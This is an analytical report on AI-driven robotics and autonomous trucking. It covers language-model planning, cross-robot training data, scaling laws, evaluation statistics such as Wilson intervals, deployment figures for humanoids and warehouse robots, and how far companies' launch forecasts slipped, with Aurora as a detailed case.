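Planning carries over more directly, because a plan can be written in words. In 2022 Google's SayCan system used a language model to choose which of a robot's existing skills to use next. Of 101 requests, the system with the PaLM language model chose a correct sequence of skills for 84 percent, and the robot completed 74 percent. With FLAN, a weaker model, the figures were 70 and 61 percent. The robot had the same skills in both cases, so a better language model was enough to make it complete more requests.

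*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's newer system, which has two models. One plans, checks whether each step has succeeded and can use tools such as web search. The other controls the robot. If someone asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the planning model can look up the weather forecast, then give the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The control model breaks this into movements lasting a few seconds each, such as taking the jacket from the wardrobe. It can also generate its own descriptions of smaller motions, such as moving the gripper to the left, before making them.

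The team tested the control model on long tasks, such as sorting clothes by colour, with and without this written reasoning, and it scored considerably higher with it. The team attributes this to the model using its language ability to break a vague request into simple steps, which are easier to turn into movements. The scores gave partial credit, so the number of fully completed tasks may have improved by a different amount.

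Better planning has a limited effect when individual movements are unreliable. SayCan's robot failed on some requests even though the plan was right, and a stronger language model would not have fixed those failures.

### Skills from other robots

Every laboratory has its own robots, so recordings would be far more useful if one robot could learn from another's. O'Neill and colleagues combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. They trained their models on nine kinds of arm. They reduced each arm's movements to seven numbers, for position, rotation and gripper opening, though the same numbers could produce quite different motions on different arms.

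The researchers then tested Google's robot on skills that were missing from its own recordings but present in those of a smaller arm called the WidowX. RT-2 succeeded 27.3 percent of the time when its robot data came only from Google's robot, and 75.8 percent when it came from all nine arms. Success fell to 42.8 percent when they removed the main WidowX dataset, so about two-thirds of the improvement depended on the WidowX recordings of those skills.

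The extra recordings made no difference to the robot's performance with new objects and rooms (62 percent before, 61 percent after), probably because web pretraining had already helped there. A small model with 35 million parameters improved on most tasks that had few recordings, but on the tasks for which Google's robot had plenty, its success rate fell from 92 to 73 percent. The 55-billion-parameter model scored 91 percent on those same tasks, so the small one probably lacked the capacity to learn from all the recordings.

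All nine of these robots were arms. The Gemini Robotics team used more varied robots: a pair of small arms called ALOHA, a pair of larger Franka arms, and Apollo, a humanoid. They tested each robot on tasks they had recorded only on another robot. Models trained on a single robot did poorly, while the model trained on all three did significantly better and completed some of the tasks.

The humanoid, which had the fewest recordings of its own, gained the most from the other robots' data. But it benefited less than the arms did from a training method that helped the model find similarities between the robots' movements. The team suspects the humanoid's body was too different. π0.7's success at folding shirts with unfamiliar industrial arms is consistent with this, since those were still two arms with grippers.

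### Predicting what will happen

A robot would also benefit from knowing that a cup will tip over if pushed at the rim. Videos show many such events, and a model that learns to predict what happens next in a video has to learn some of the regularities behind them.

*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) outlines several ways to use a video model. The model can generate a short video of the task being done, from which a second network works out the movements the robot would need. Developers can also use the video model as the starting point for a policy, much as RT-2 started from an image-and-text model. In a third approach, a world-action model learns to predict the video and the robot's actions together.

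Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, is an early measured example of transfer from video to robots. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the goal, the model predicted the results of various actions and chose the one predicted to bring the robot closest to it. The robot picked up and placed objects 65 to 80 percent of the time in laboratories from which the model had no recordings. But the model took about 16 seconds to choose each action, and picking up a cup is one of the easiest tasks for a robot.

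This result shows that predictions learned largely from video can guide a real robot, but not how much the video contributed compared with the robot recordings. Video also doesn't record forces. A clip of a person tightening a jar lid looks much the same whether the lid is loose or nearly stuck.

### Scaling laws

Language models improved so steadily partly because their developers could predict the benefit of more data and computing power. The prediction error tends to follow a power law:

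L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the amount of data, L is the error, and D_c and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α), however much data there was to begin with, so each further reduction by that factor takes twice as much new data as the last.

The Tsinghua researchers looked for a similar law in robot handling. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and ran more than 15,000 tests on real robots. The number of different places and objects in the training data mattered most. With 32 places, each with its own object, going beyond about 50 demonstrations per place made little difference. Four people then spent an afternoon collecting demonstrations of two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. The resulting policies succeeded almost 90 percent of the time in eight places that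 were not in the training data.

One of the original tasks was to put a computer mouse on its pad, facing forward. With 32 training places, the robot scored 0.933 out of 1, a shortfall of 0.067. The researchers' power law predicts a score of 0.99 with 1,191 places. These two figures imply an exponent α of about 0.53, so doubling the number of places would multiply the shortfall by 2^(−0.53), or about 0.69. Going from 32 to 64 places would reduce it from 0.067 to about 0.047.

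At this rate, a score of 0.999 would take demonstrations from roughly 95,000 places. That is a long extrapolation from a law fitted to six data points, and nobody would try to reach such a score with demonstrations alone. The amount of data needed for high reliability helps explain why developers let robots practise a task once they can do it reasonably well.

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, reports a power law over much more data. The company pretrained models on different portions of its 270,000 hours of recordings, then trained each on 16 groups of tasks. In all 16, models pretrained on more data predicted the next action with less error. Model size also mattered. A model with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six and seven billion kept improving.

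The Tsinghua researchers found that prediction error often did not track real-world performance, because a policy can closely resemble its demonstrations on average and still miss the handle of a cup. Generalist partly answered this objection with blind tests on real robots, in which more pretraining data also led to higher success rates.

Driving has similar scaling laws. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers (*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, 2025). The models received the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the road layout and the traffic lights. They predicted how up to eight road users, including Waymo's own car, would move over the next 11 seconds. They generated each prediction one small movement at a time, much as a language model generates words.

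The driving models' error fell as a power law when the researchers increased computing power, model size and data together. Their results suggest using a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many training examples when computing power increases tenfold. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, which helps because a car has to run its model on board.

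The researchers also let the models drive in 30-second simulations. Failures became less common as the models were trained with more computing power, which is better evidence than prediction error alone. The failure rate can't be converted into a crash rate, because a simulation counted as a failure if the car either caused a collision or travelled much further, or much less far, than the human driver had. Improvement in prediction began to level off at the largest amounts of computing power. The models may have been approaching the limit of how predictable road users are, or the researchers may have needed more varied data.

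The Waymo models learned from driving records, without first learning from web text. So their results show that the training methods behind language models also work for driving, but they are not evidence that knowledge from language models makes a car drive better.

### The 100,000-year data gap

If more data reliably improves robots, the obvious difficulty is getting enough of it. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large image-and-text model. He put the largest reported set of teleoperated robot recordings at about one year. In a January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), he still saw this shortage as the main reason robots lagged behind chatbots.

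Collection has grown quickly since then. By April 2026 Generalist had more than half a million hours of recordings, or about 57 years. Goldberg's figure for language models, 100,000 years, is still about 1,750 times larger. In November 2025 the company was adding 10,000 hours a week, and at that rate it would take about 1,700 years to reach 100,000 years of recordings. The company had described collection as accelerating, but its total grew at roughly the same rate over the next five months.

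But nobody knows whether robots need 100,000 years of data. Much of the text used to train language models covers history, law, programming and other subjects that a robot doesn't need for folding laundry, and a robot can get some general knowledge from an existing model. Goldberg's comparison is a useful measure of how little physical data exists, but a poor basis for predicting when general-purpose robots will arrive.

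Video of people is the largest untapped source of training data for robots. Goldberg estimated that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, but he considers it unreliable for training because software can't recover exact finger movements from flat images. Recordings that companies make specifically to train robots may be more useful. Figure's Helix 2.5 did far worse in unfamiliar homes when trained without them.

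Wearable devices give more precise measurements than ordinary video. Unlike teleoperation, they do not require a robot for each person recording, and they capture people working at normal speed. Generalist pretrained its GEN-1 model entirely on recordings from people wearing such devices, then trained it on about an hour of robot data for each task. GEN-1 could fold a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for the company's previous model and for π0.

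Generalist compared three versions of its robot model on servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 without pretraining, given only the task data, succeeded 19 percent of the time on average, compared with 64 percent for the pretrained GEN-0 and 99 percent for GEN-1. The rise from 19 to 64 percent is the best measure of what pretraining contributed, because it compares two versions of the same model. GEN-1 also had practice on the tasks, human guidance and better software for running the model, which account for an unknown part of the rise to 99 percent. The company chose the tasks and acknowledged that others it had tried did not reach this level.

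These results also challenge the idea that robots should start from language models. About 99 percent of GEN-1's parameters started from random values, according to Generalist (2026), which calls image-and-text pretraining a "crutch" for developers without enough physical data. GEN-1 is good evidence that physical recordings can replace much of that pretraining for tasks like packing phones, but weaker evidence that they can for understanding unusual requests in unfamiliar homes, where RT-2 and its successors gained the most from pretraining.

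Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that already do useful work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. The machines combine learned models with conventional engineering, so they were reliable enough to sell before they had much data. Customers then paid for the sorting that produced more data. However, this data is mostly about sorting, so it may help with a related job such as stacking packages, but much less with dressing a patient.

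World models could make each hour of real data more useful by generating variations of it. But they can't easily supply information missing from their training data. So a model that has never learned how a stiff plug resists being pushed may generate a convincing video of the plug sliding in too easily.

### Language and world models on the road

Driverless-vehicle developers record ordinary traffic all day, so they mainly want help with rare events. An image-and-text model may recognise a burning car or interpret a handwritten "road closed" sign even if the company's vehicles have never encountered one.

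The simplest use of a large model is to search and label old recordings, where speed hardly matters. A more ambitious use is to let it drive. In 2024 Waymo's researchers built EMMA, an experimental version of Google's Gemini model that took camera images and wrote out a path for the car. It performed well on standard tests, but it could process only a few images at a time, used neither lidar nor radar, and needed a lot of computing power. It is more practical for a large model to advise a faster driving system, or to help train a smaller model that can run in the vehicle.

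Developers mostly use world models for simulation. In February 2026 Waymo introduced one, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that can generate matching camera and lidar data for events its cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado. Developers can use these scenes to find mistakes in their software. As with older simulations, they still have to check that simulated objects behave realistically, for example that a skidding lorry skids as a real one would.

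Waabi relies more on simulation than most truck developers. It uses recorded sensor data to build digital copies of real roads, then trains and tests its driving model on altered versions of those copies. The company says this lets its trucks adapt to new routes with far fewer miles of real driving, and that the same model can drive trucks and robotaxis. Its Texas freight runs probably still had a person aboard, so they can't yet show how well the approach works without one.

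Aurora said in its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that its system had become general enough to expand across the southern United States, because interstates are similar across states. Each new route also needs a detailed map, and Aurora's software can now draw parts of it with little or no human help. The company credited these two changes, rather than a language or world model, for its faster expansion.

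The dates support Aurora's claim that later routes are easier. Aurora, founded in 2017, took about eight years to begin driverless runs between Dallas and Houston, then about six months to add Fort Worth to El Paso. By February 2026 it had extended that route to Phoenix and begun supervised runs between Dallas and Laredo. Most of the first eight years went into building the system itself, so the comparison exaggerates how much faster Aurora has become at learning new roads. Aurora also had to deal with bad weather, which limited its driverless operations in Texas about 40 percent of the time in 2025, including on familiar routes.

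## How well learned robots work outside the laboratory

A video of a robot shows that it can do a task, but not how often it succeeds. Customers need to know its success rate in their own building, how fast it works and how often someone has to help it. A few careful studies have measured success rates, and some companies now publish figures from paid work, though less consistently.

### Why videos and small trials mislead

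Suppose a robot folds a shirt in one of every five attempts. A company that films ten attempts has an 89 percent chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and a video of that success will look like one of a robot that never fails. A blog post about robots by the software company Red Hat describes such repeated takes, as well as people in the background who send the robot commands throughout a demonstration.

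Full teleoperation can be as hard to spot. When Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event in October 2024, people were remotely controlling some of their actions. A demonstration like this is good evidence about the robot's body but not about its policy. Brooks points out that researchers will do everything they can to help a robot through a demonstration, whereas a customer's robot has to work without its designers' help.

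Robots also tend to do best in surroundings that resemble their training data, and small changes can make them fail. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, tested a policy on cooking bacon in simulated kitchens. It scored zero on average, while their version from the previous year had scored 0.757 out of 1. In seven of the ten test kitchens, the bacon was on a fridge shelf about 41 centimetres lower than in any of the 199 training demonstrations. The policy also failed in the other three kitchens, so the shelf was probably not the only problem. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) reports that adding a mirror to the scene can cause otherwise successful policies to fail.

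Small trials are a subtler problem. Robotics researchers usually run only 20 to 30 trials, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*. If a robot succeeds in 18 trials out of 20, its measured success rate p is 90 percent. For n trials, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate, called the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

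With p = 0.9 and n = 20, this gives (0.996 ± 0.163) / 1.192, or 70 to 97 percent. The robot might fail anywhere from once in 35 attempts to nearly once in three. More trials narrow the range. For example, one policy in *ManipScope* (2026) picked up a dumbbell in 90 of 100 trials, which gives an interval of 82.6 to 94.5 percent.

Running only a few trials can also make the worse of two policies look better. If one policy's true success rate is 70 percent and another's is 80 percent, the worse one will score higher in about 18 percent of comparisons with 20 trials per policy.

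The results in *X-World* (2026) are typical. The new policy succeeded in 98 of 120 trials and π0.5 in 54, a difference much too large to be due to chance. But each of the six tasks had only 20 trials. The new policy's success rates ranged from 75 percent (confidence interval 53 to 89 percent) to 95 percent (76 to 99 percent), so it isn't clear that some tasks were harder than others. These intervals account only for chance variation under the conditions tested, not for the effects of a different room or different objects.

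### Reliability over a working day

If a robot succeeds at each of n independent steps with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. A robot that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time therefore completes a twenty-step task only 82 percent of the time. To complete this task 99 percent of the time, it would have to succeed at each step 99.95 percent of the time.

The table shows what different success rates mean for a robot that does one short task a minute. The last column estimates how many successes in a row would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the robot was at least that reliable, using the 3/n rule from the discussion of truck safety.

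| Success rate | Average time between failures | Failures per eight-hour shift | Successes in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 minutes | 48 | 30 |
| 99% | 100 minutes | 4.8 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 17 hours | 0.5 | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 167 hours | 0.05 | 30,000 |

These differences largely determine how much labour a robot saves. Suppose each attempt at a task takes one minute and each failure takes a worker five minutes to fix. At a 90 percent success rate, a robot works for an average of ten minutes and then waits for five, so one worker can look after three robots at most. At 99 percent, the limit is 21. The real numbers would be lower, because two robots will sometimes fail at once.

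A truck needs to be far more reliable than a robot that moves plastic boxes, for which one dropped box in 1,000 might be acceptable. At 60 mph, a truck that drove correctly in 99.9 percent of minutes would fail once every 1,000 miles. Human-driven vehicles are in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles, and someone dies about once every 80 million miles. If every failure led to a crash, the truck would crash 300 times as often as the average human driver. Many failures don't lead to a crash, because the truck can pull over or ask for remote assistance, but it needs to make mistakes it can't recover from about as rarely as humans do.

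### The Toyota study

The Toyota Research Institute ran one of the most carefully designed tests of learned robots, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The researchers trained a large behaviour model, a policy for many different tasks, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. They then trained it further on each test task and compared it with policies of the same design that had learned only that task.

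The robot had two arms mounted at a table. Three of its eight real-world tasks were short, such as turning a mug the right way up. The other five were long and absent from the original training data. They included setting a breakfast table, installing a bicycle's brake rotor, and coring and slicing an apple.

Evaluators ran the policies in random order without knowing which one was controlling the robot. Before each trial they matched the objects to a picture laid over the camera view, so every policy started from the same arrangement. They ran 50 trials for each combination of task, policy and condition, 1,800 in all. Other staff rechecked about a quarter of the recordings, and in 2.3 percent of those they disagreed about whether the robot had succeeded.

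The broadly trained model did significantly better across the five long tasks combined. Its success rate was significantly higher on two of the tasks, and its partial progress was significantly greater on four. The policy trained only to set the breakfast table never completed that task in 50 attempts. The broadly trained model sometimes completed it, and made more progress than the single-task policy even with only 15 percent of the task's demonstrations. The Toyota researchers concluded that broad training reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a new task by a factor of three to five.

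The results were weaker when the model got no extra training on the test task. In eight real-world comparisons on short tasks from its original training data, it was never significantly better than the single-task policy and was significantly worse in three. The study therefore supports broad training as a good starting point for a specialist, but not the claim that one model can already do everything.

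The absolute success rates are a poor measure of how useful such robots would be, because the researchers made the tasks hard, aiming for success about half the time. After the trials, they found that a coding error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, but a smaller test in simulation suggested that the error made little difference under normal conditions.

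The researchers could detect many of these effects only because they ran more trials than usual, and they warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. When Badithela and colleagues reanalysed the Toyota data in 2026, they found a task on which even 50 trials per policy were too few to tell two of the three policies apart.

### RoboArena

The Toyota trials were tightly controlled, but all took place at one institute's robot stations. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) gave up some of that control in *RoboArena* to test policies in many more places. Evaluators at seven universities and other institutions used the same kind of single arm on a movable table, but chose their own rooms, objects and tasks.

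For each comparison, an evaluator ran two unidentified policies one after the other from the same starting arrangement. They scored how far each one got, chose a favourite and explained why. Evaluators made 612 comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also scored the other five policies on each task, which brought the total to 4,284 trials.

The policies handled new rooms, lighting and camera positions fairly well. They were best at picking up, pushing, opening and closing things. They did poorly with tools, cloth, precise alignment and instructions with several steps, and sometimes froze. The best of the seven was π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs its actions as text-like symbols. Badithela and colleagues report that its average progress was 0.46 out of 1, while the worst policy averaged 0.05.

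A robot with average progress of 0.46 may have finished fewer than 46 percent of its tasks. RoboLab is a simulated test by NVIDIA whose rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's. In RoboLab, π0-FAST completed 98 of 420 trials (23 percent) in one group of tasks and 14 of 220 (6 percent) in another.

By 2026 the RoboArena data covered at least 15 policies. Dream-Zero, a newer policy, had the highest average progress, 0.606 over 58 comparisons, while π0.5 averaged 0.476 over 564. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.4, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 1, Dream-Zero's true average is probably between 0.50 and 0.71. Dream-Zero may well be better than π0.5, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

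RoboArena's leaderboard uses a method that always produces a complete ranking, however little data it has. Badithela and colleagues found that this method ranked one policy fourth out of 15 after only eight comparisons, and reversed the order of some policies as more data came in. Their own method ranks one policy above another only when the evidence is strong enough, and it left many of the 15 tied.

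Opening the evaluation to outside teams also created a risk of bias. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that teams that volunteered to compare policies often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, which could bias the results if they dropped the ones that were going badly. The leaderboard now marks policies with few trials. *RoboColosseum* (2026), which describes a newer distributed test, notes that RoboArena uses only one kind of robot and that letting evaluators choose tasks freely makes it hard to vary one condition at a time.

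### Household tasks in simulation

Household chores are often much longer than RoboArena's tasks, so most large tests of them take place in simulation. The BEHAVIOR Challenge has 100 simulated chores, from switching on a radio to cooking a meal. Teams receive 200 teleoperated demonstrations of each chore, and their robot must finish within 1.5 times the demonstrations' average length. A trial counts as a full success only if the robot meets every goal, such as having each dish in the right cupboard. Otherwise the trial's score is the fraction of goals the robot met.

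Larchenko and colleagues won the 2025 challenge and came ninth in 2026. In their own run of the official test, their 2026 entry fully completed 27.3 percent of trials and scored 0.446 on average. Eight teams ranked higher, so these results are not the best that robots could do on these tasks.

Their learned policy's average score on the 50 tasks used in both challenges rose from 0.260 to 0.371 in a year, even though the time limit was shorter. In ten tasks that the team reviewed in detail, the robot fell less often and made fewer mistakes in the order of its actions. However, clumsiness in picking up and placing objects caused about as many failures as before, partly because more attempts got far enough to reach the difficult handling.

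On 14 of the 100 tasks, the team replaced its learned policy with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model. Astra practised each task in the simulator and kept notes on what worked. During the test, it wrote short programs to locate objects and move the arms. It averaged 0.639 on these tasks, against 0.108 for the learned policy. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because the team chose tasks on which the policy was weak and Astra had usually done better during practice.

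This is striking evidence that progress in language models can carry over to robots, but Astra's method is far from practical. A typical trial took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than the simulated action, and cost tens of dollars. The simulation paused while Astra computed its next action, but food in a real pan would keep cooking. The simulated depth measurements were also accurate to about a thousandth of a millimetre, which no ordinary robot camera can match.

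Astra also led the simulated ranking on another benchmark, *RoboDojo* (2026), in September 2026. According to *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), it succeeded in 22.5 percent of trials, compared with 19.3 percent for DM0.5, the best dedicated robot policy. Its lead came mainly from tasks that tested generalisation (30.5 percent against 11.0). It did much worse than DM0.5 on tasks that required precision (4.0 percent against 16.8).

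### Robots shipped and robots at work

Most robots that make money for their owners are specialised machines, such as programmed factory arms. Five million robots work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026).

Humanoids are far less common, and many of them do no manual work. Companies shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by HumanoidMegaHub's *The Intelligence Platform for Humanoid Robotics*, an industry news site. AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped about 4,600 robots in the third quarter, or 28.8 percent of the total. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth, and a robot can attract visitors there without handling anything. According to *Humanoid robots are starting real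 jobs* (Sellers, 2026), most humanoids were still in laboratories and showrooms in October. Probably only a small fraction of the humanoids shipped are doing paid manual work.

Production capacity and customer agreements are even weaker evidence that robots are doing useful work. The Chinese company UBTech opened a factory in September 2026 that should be able to make more than 10,000 humanoid and wheeled robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids in its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

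Most figures on robots that handle objects at work come from the companies themselves. The table gives some of the most informative ones, though several are more than a year old. A dash means the company did not give that figure with the others.

| Robot and setting | Work done | Speed | Failures and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Vulcan, warehouses (May 2025) | Over 500,000 items put on shelves | About the same as a person | Can handle about 75% of item types; leaves the rest to people |
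| Agility's Digit, GXO warehouse (November 2025) | Over 100,000 plastic boxes moved | – | – |
| Figure 02, BMW car plant (November 2025) | Over 90,000 metal parts loaded in about 1,250 hours | 37 seconds to load three parts | Targets of over 99% correct placement and no interventions per shift |
| UBTech's Walker S2, factories (January 2026) | Stacking boxes, checking quality | 30 to 50% of a person's output | – |
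| Xiaomi's humanoid, car plant (March 2026) | Nuts fitted during a three-hour run | Kept up with a 76-second production cycle | 90.2% success |
| Dyna's robot arms, napkin folding (April 2025) | Over 850 napkins in 24 hours | About 60% of a person's speed | 99.4% success, no interventions |

Companies also rarely say how many robots did the work, which makes the totals hard to interpret. US operators of automated vehicles must report crashes to a federal agency, but robot makers do not have to report how often their machines need help.

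#### Warehouses

Learned handling has gone furthest in warehouses, mostly with arms fixed in place, such as those in Ambi's sorting machines. Amazon said in 2025 that it had a million robots, but most of them move shelves or carts and don't handle individual items. In December 2026 HumanoidMegaHub reported that Amazon was running a new 62-billion-parameter model on 500 robots, or about one in 2,000 of that total.

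Agility's Digit robots began paid work at the GXO site in mid-2024, so their total of 100,000 boxes works out to roughly 280 per working day. A person moving two boxes a minute could do that in under two and a half hours. The total is good evidence that a humanoid can keep doing a paid job for more than a year, but not that it can replace a full-time worker. By November 2026 Agility also had a pilot with the farm machinery maker AGCO, according to The CODEW's *Autonomous & Robotics Watch* (2026).

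#### Factories

Figure's robots put sheet-metal parts into a fixture for welding at BMW's plant in South Carolina. They ran for 1,250 hours over about 11 months, somewhat less than one person working full-time. The task was useful and required placing parts to within a few millimetres, but the parts and the fixture were always the same, so a conventional programmed arm could probably have done it.

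Xiaomi's result shows why a success rate of 90 percent is not enough on a production line. With a 76-second cycle, the robot would fail about every 13 minutes, and a worker would have to stay nearby. Slowness is less of a problem. If UBTech's robot worked for 20 hours a day at 30 to 50 percent of a person's output, it would do 6 to 10 hours of human work, as long as it didn't need much help.

Tesla planned to use Optimus on a large scale in its own factories first. In January 2026 Elon Musk told investors that the robot was still in research and development and was not doing a significant amount of work there.

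#### Laundries and similar services

Dyna, a Californian start-up, offers robots to hotels, restaurants and laundries. The results of its 24-hour napkin-folding test are unusually informative because they include the number of attempts, the speed and the interventions. The robot succeeded with 99.4 percent of 850 napkins, failing on about five, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 98.6 to 99.7 percent for the true success rate. It worked at 60 percent of human speed, so it folded as many napkins in 24 hours as a person would in about 14. But napkins are flat, square and nearly identical, so the result may not apply to a hamper of mixed clothing, and 24 hours is too short to establish how reliably the robot would work over a year at a customer's site.

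#### Homes

Homes are the hardest setting because each one is different and has no technician on hand. Figure's 56 percent success rate in unfamiliar homes is a good research result, but a robot with that rate would fail at nearly half its chores.

The Californian company 1X began taking orders for its NEO home humanoid in October 2025, at $20,000, and planned to start deliveries in 2026. When NEO can't do a chore, the owner can book a time for a 1X employee to operate it remotely. The employee sees the home through the robot's cameras. This lets 1X sell the robot before it works reliably on its own and collect training data from real homes, but the owner gives up some privacy and 1X still has to pay someone for the work.

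When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried NEO before it went on sale, the robot took about a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby fridge and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. An operator was controlling it the whole time, so the slowness came from the robot's body and controls, not from a lack of intelligence. A learned policy may eventually move faster than an operator can, as Physical Intelligence's robots did after practising. At the launch, 1X did not say how many of its chores NEO finishes without an operator, which buyers would need to know to judge how well it works by itself.

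## What companies promised and when it happened

Companies that build driverless trucks and robots have announced many launch dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. One simple measure is the slippage ratio, which is the time a milestone took, counted from the day of the forecast, divided by the time the forecast allowed. A company that promised a product in two years and delivered it in three has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio below 1 means the product arrived early.

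Where a company named only a year, the ratios below use 31 December of that year as the deadline. For promises that companies may still keep, the ratios include time only up to early December 2026, so they are minimums. "Never" means the company closed or gave up the project.

| Made | Promise | Target | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2016 | Ford: robotaxis without a steering wheel | 2021 | Its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 | Never |
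| Oct 2016 | Tesla: a car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | An owner made a similar trip, supervising the car, in December 2025 | 7.7 |
| Mar 2017 | Otto's co-founder: driverless trucks routine on US freeways | Mar 2027 | A few southern routes so far | Not yet due |
| Nov 2017 | GM: robotaxi service in big cities | 2019 | Paid driverless rides from June 2022; GM stopped funding them in December 2024 | 2.2 |
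| Apr 2019 | Tesla: a million robotaxis | 2020 | Not reached | Over 4.5 |
| June 2019 | Starsky: 25 driverless trucks | 2020 | Closed in 2020 | Never |
| July 2020 | TuSimple: a factory-built driverless truck with Navistar | 2024 | Navistar left in December 2022 | Never |
| Dec 2020 | Gatik: driverless deliveries for Walmart | 2021 | August 2021 | 0.6 |
| Early 2021 | TuSimple: a run on public roads with nobody aboard | End of 2021 | December 2021 | 1.0 |
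| June 2021 | Embark: commercial driverless trucks | 2024 | Sold in May 2023 | Never |
| July 2021 | Aurora: driverless trucks | End of 2023 | April 2025 | 1.5 |
| Aug 2021 | Tesla: a prototype of its Optimus humanoid | 2022 | September 2022 | 0.8 |
| Nov 2021 | Aurora: driverless ride-hailing | 2024 | Not launched | Over 1.6 |
| Nov 2022 | Aurora: driverless trucks (revised date) | End of 2024 | April 2025 | 1.1 |
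| Apr 2023 | Waymo: trucks, after a short delay | "A few quarters" later than planned | Shelved in July 2023 | No exact date |
| July 2023 | Torc: driverless trucks | 2027 | In development | Not yet due |
| Sept 2023 | Agility: first Digit humanoids for customers | 2024 | June 2024 | 0.6 |
| Early 2024 | Kodiak: driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston | End of 2024 | Not launched by 1 December 2026 | About 3 so far |
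| July 2024 | Tesla: useful Optimus robots in its own factories | 2025 | Still not doing significant work in January 2026 | Over 1 |
| 2025 | PlusAI: driverless trucks | 2027 | In development | Not yet due |

The oldest of the truck forecasts could still turn out to be roughly right. Lior Ron co-founded Otto, a driverless-truck start-up that Uber bought in 2016. Vanian (2017) reported in *In 10 Years, Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Trucking, Says Otto Exec* that in March 2017 Ron expected driverless trucks to drive routinely on US freeways within ten years, with people still driving in cities. That has already happened if "routinely" means regular freight runs on some freeways, but he will almost certainly be wrong if it means freeways all over the country. Uber stopped developing trucks in 2018, little more than a year after the forecast.

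### Aurora's first promise in detail

Aurora announced in July 2021 that it would go public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company that raises money on the stock market and then buys a business. FreightWaves' *PACCAR, Volvo invest in self-driving tech company Aurora’s $10.6B SPAC* reported that Aurora planned to launch its first driverless truck by the end of 2023. That deadline was 899 days after the announcement. How late Aurora was depends on which event counts as the launch.

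| Milestone | Date | Days from forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paid load with nobody in the driver's seat | 27 April 2025 | 1,382 | 1.5 |
| Trucks running without an observer | 22 July 2026 | 1,833 | 2.0 |
| 200 trucks in service | End of 2026, if Aurora meets its target | 1,995 | 2.2 |

Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, rode in the back seat of the April 2025 truck and watched YouTube (Urmson, 2025, *Aurora Delivers*). An observer also rode in the back on some later trips, before Aurora moved that person to the driver's seat in May at Paccar's request (Urmson, 2025, *Updating Our Driverless Operations*). By then the trucks had covered more than 6,000 miles with the driver's seat empty.

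April 2025 is a fair date for judging the software, because no human drove from then on. July 2026 is a better date for judging how much labour the trucks save, because an observer also has to be paid. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) called the July launch a "reboot" of the 2025 one. Even then, a company spokeswoman said a roadside assistance specialist might sometimes ride along.

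Aurora was further behind on the size of its fleet. In January 2024 it planned to launch with about 20 driverless trucks by the end of that year (Transport Topics' *Who's Still In Autonomous Trucking?*). In late July 2026 it had 25 trucks operating, but only a handful were the new model that runs without an observer (Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026)). By then 2.6 times the planned period had passed, and Aurora still had fewer than 20 trucks running without observers.

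Aurora is much further behind on the revenue it promised investors than on its launch, which came two years late. The SPAC deal valued the company at $10.6 billion, or 5.3 times its estimated revenue for 2027, which implies an estimate of $2 billion. Aurora's more recent guidance is roughly $200 million.

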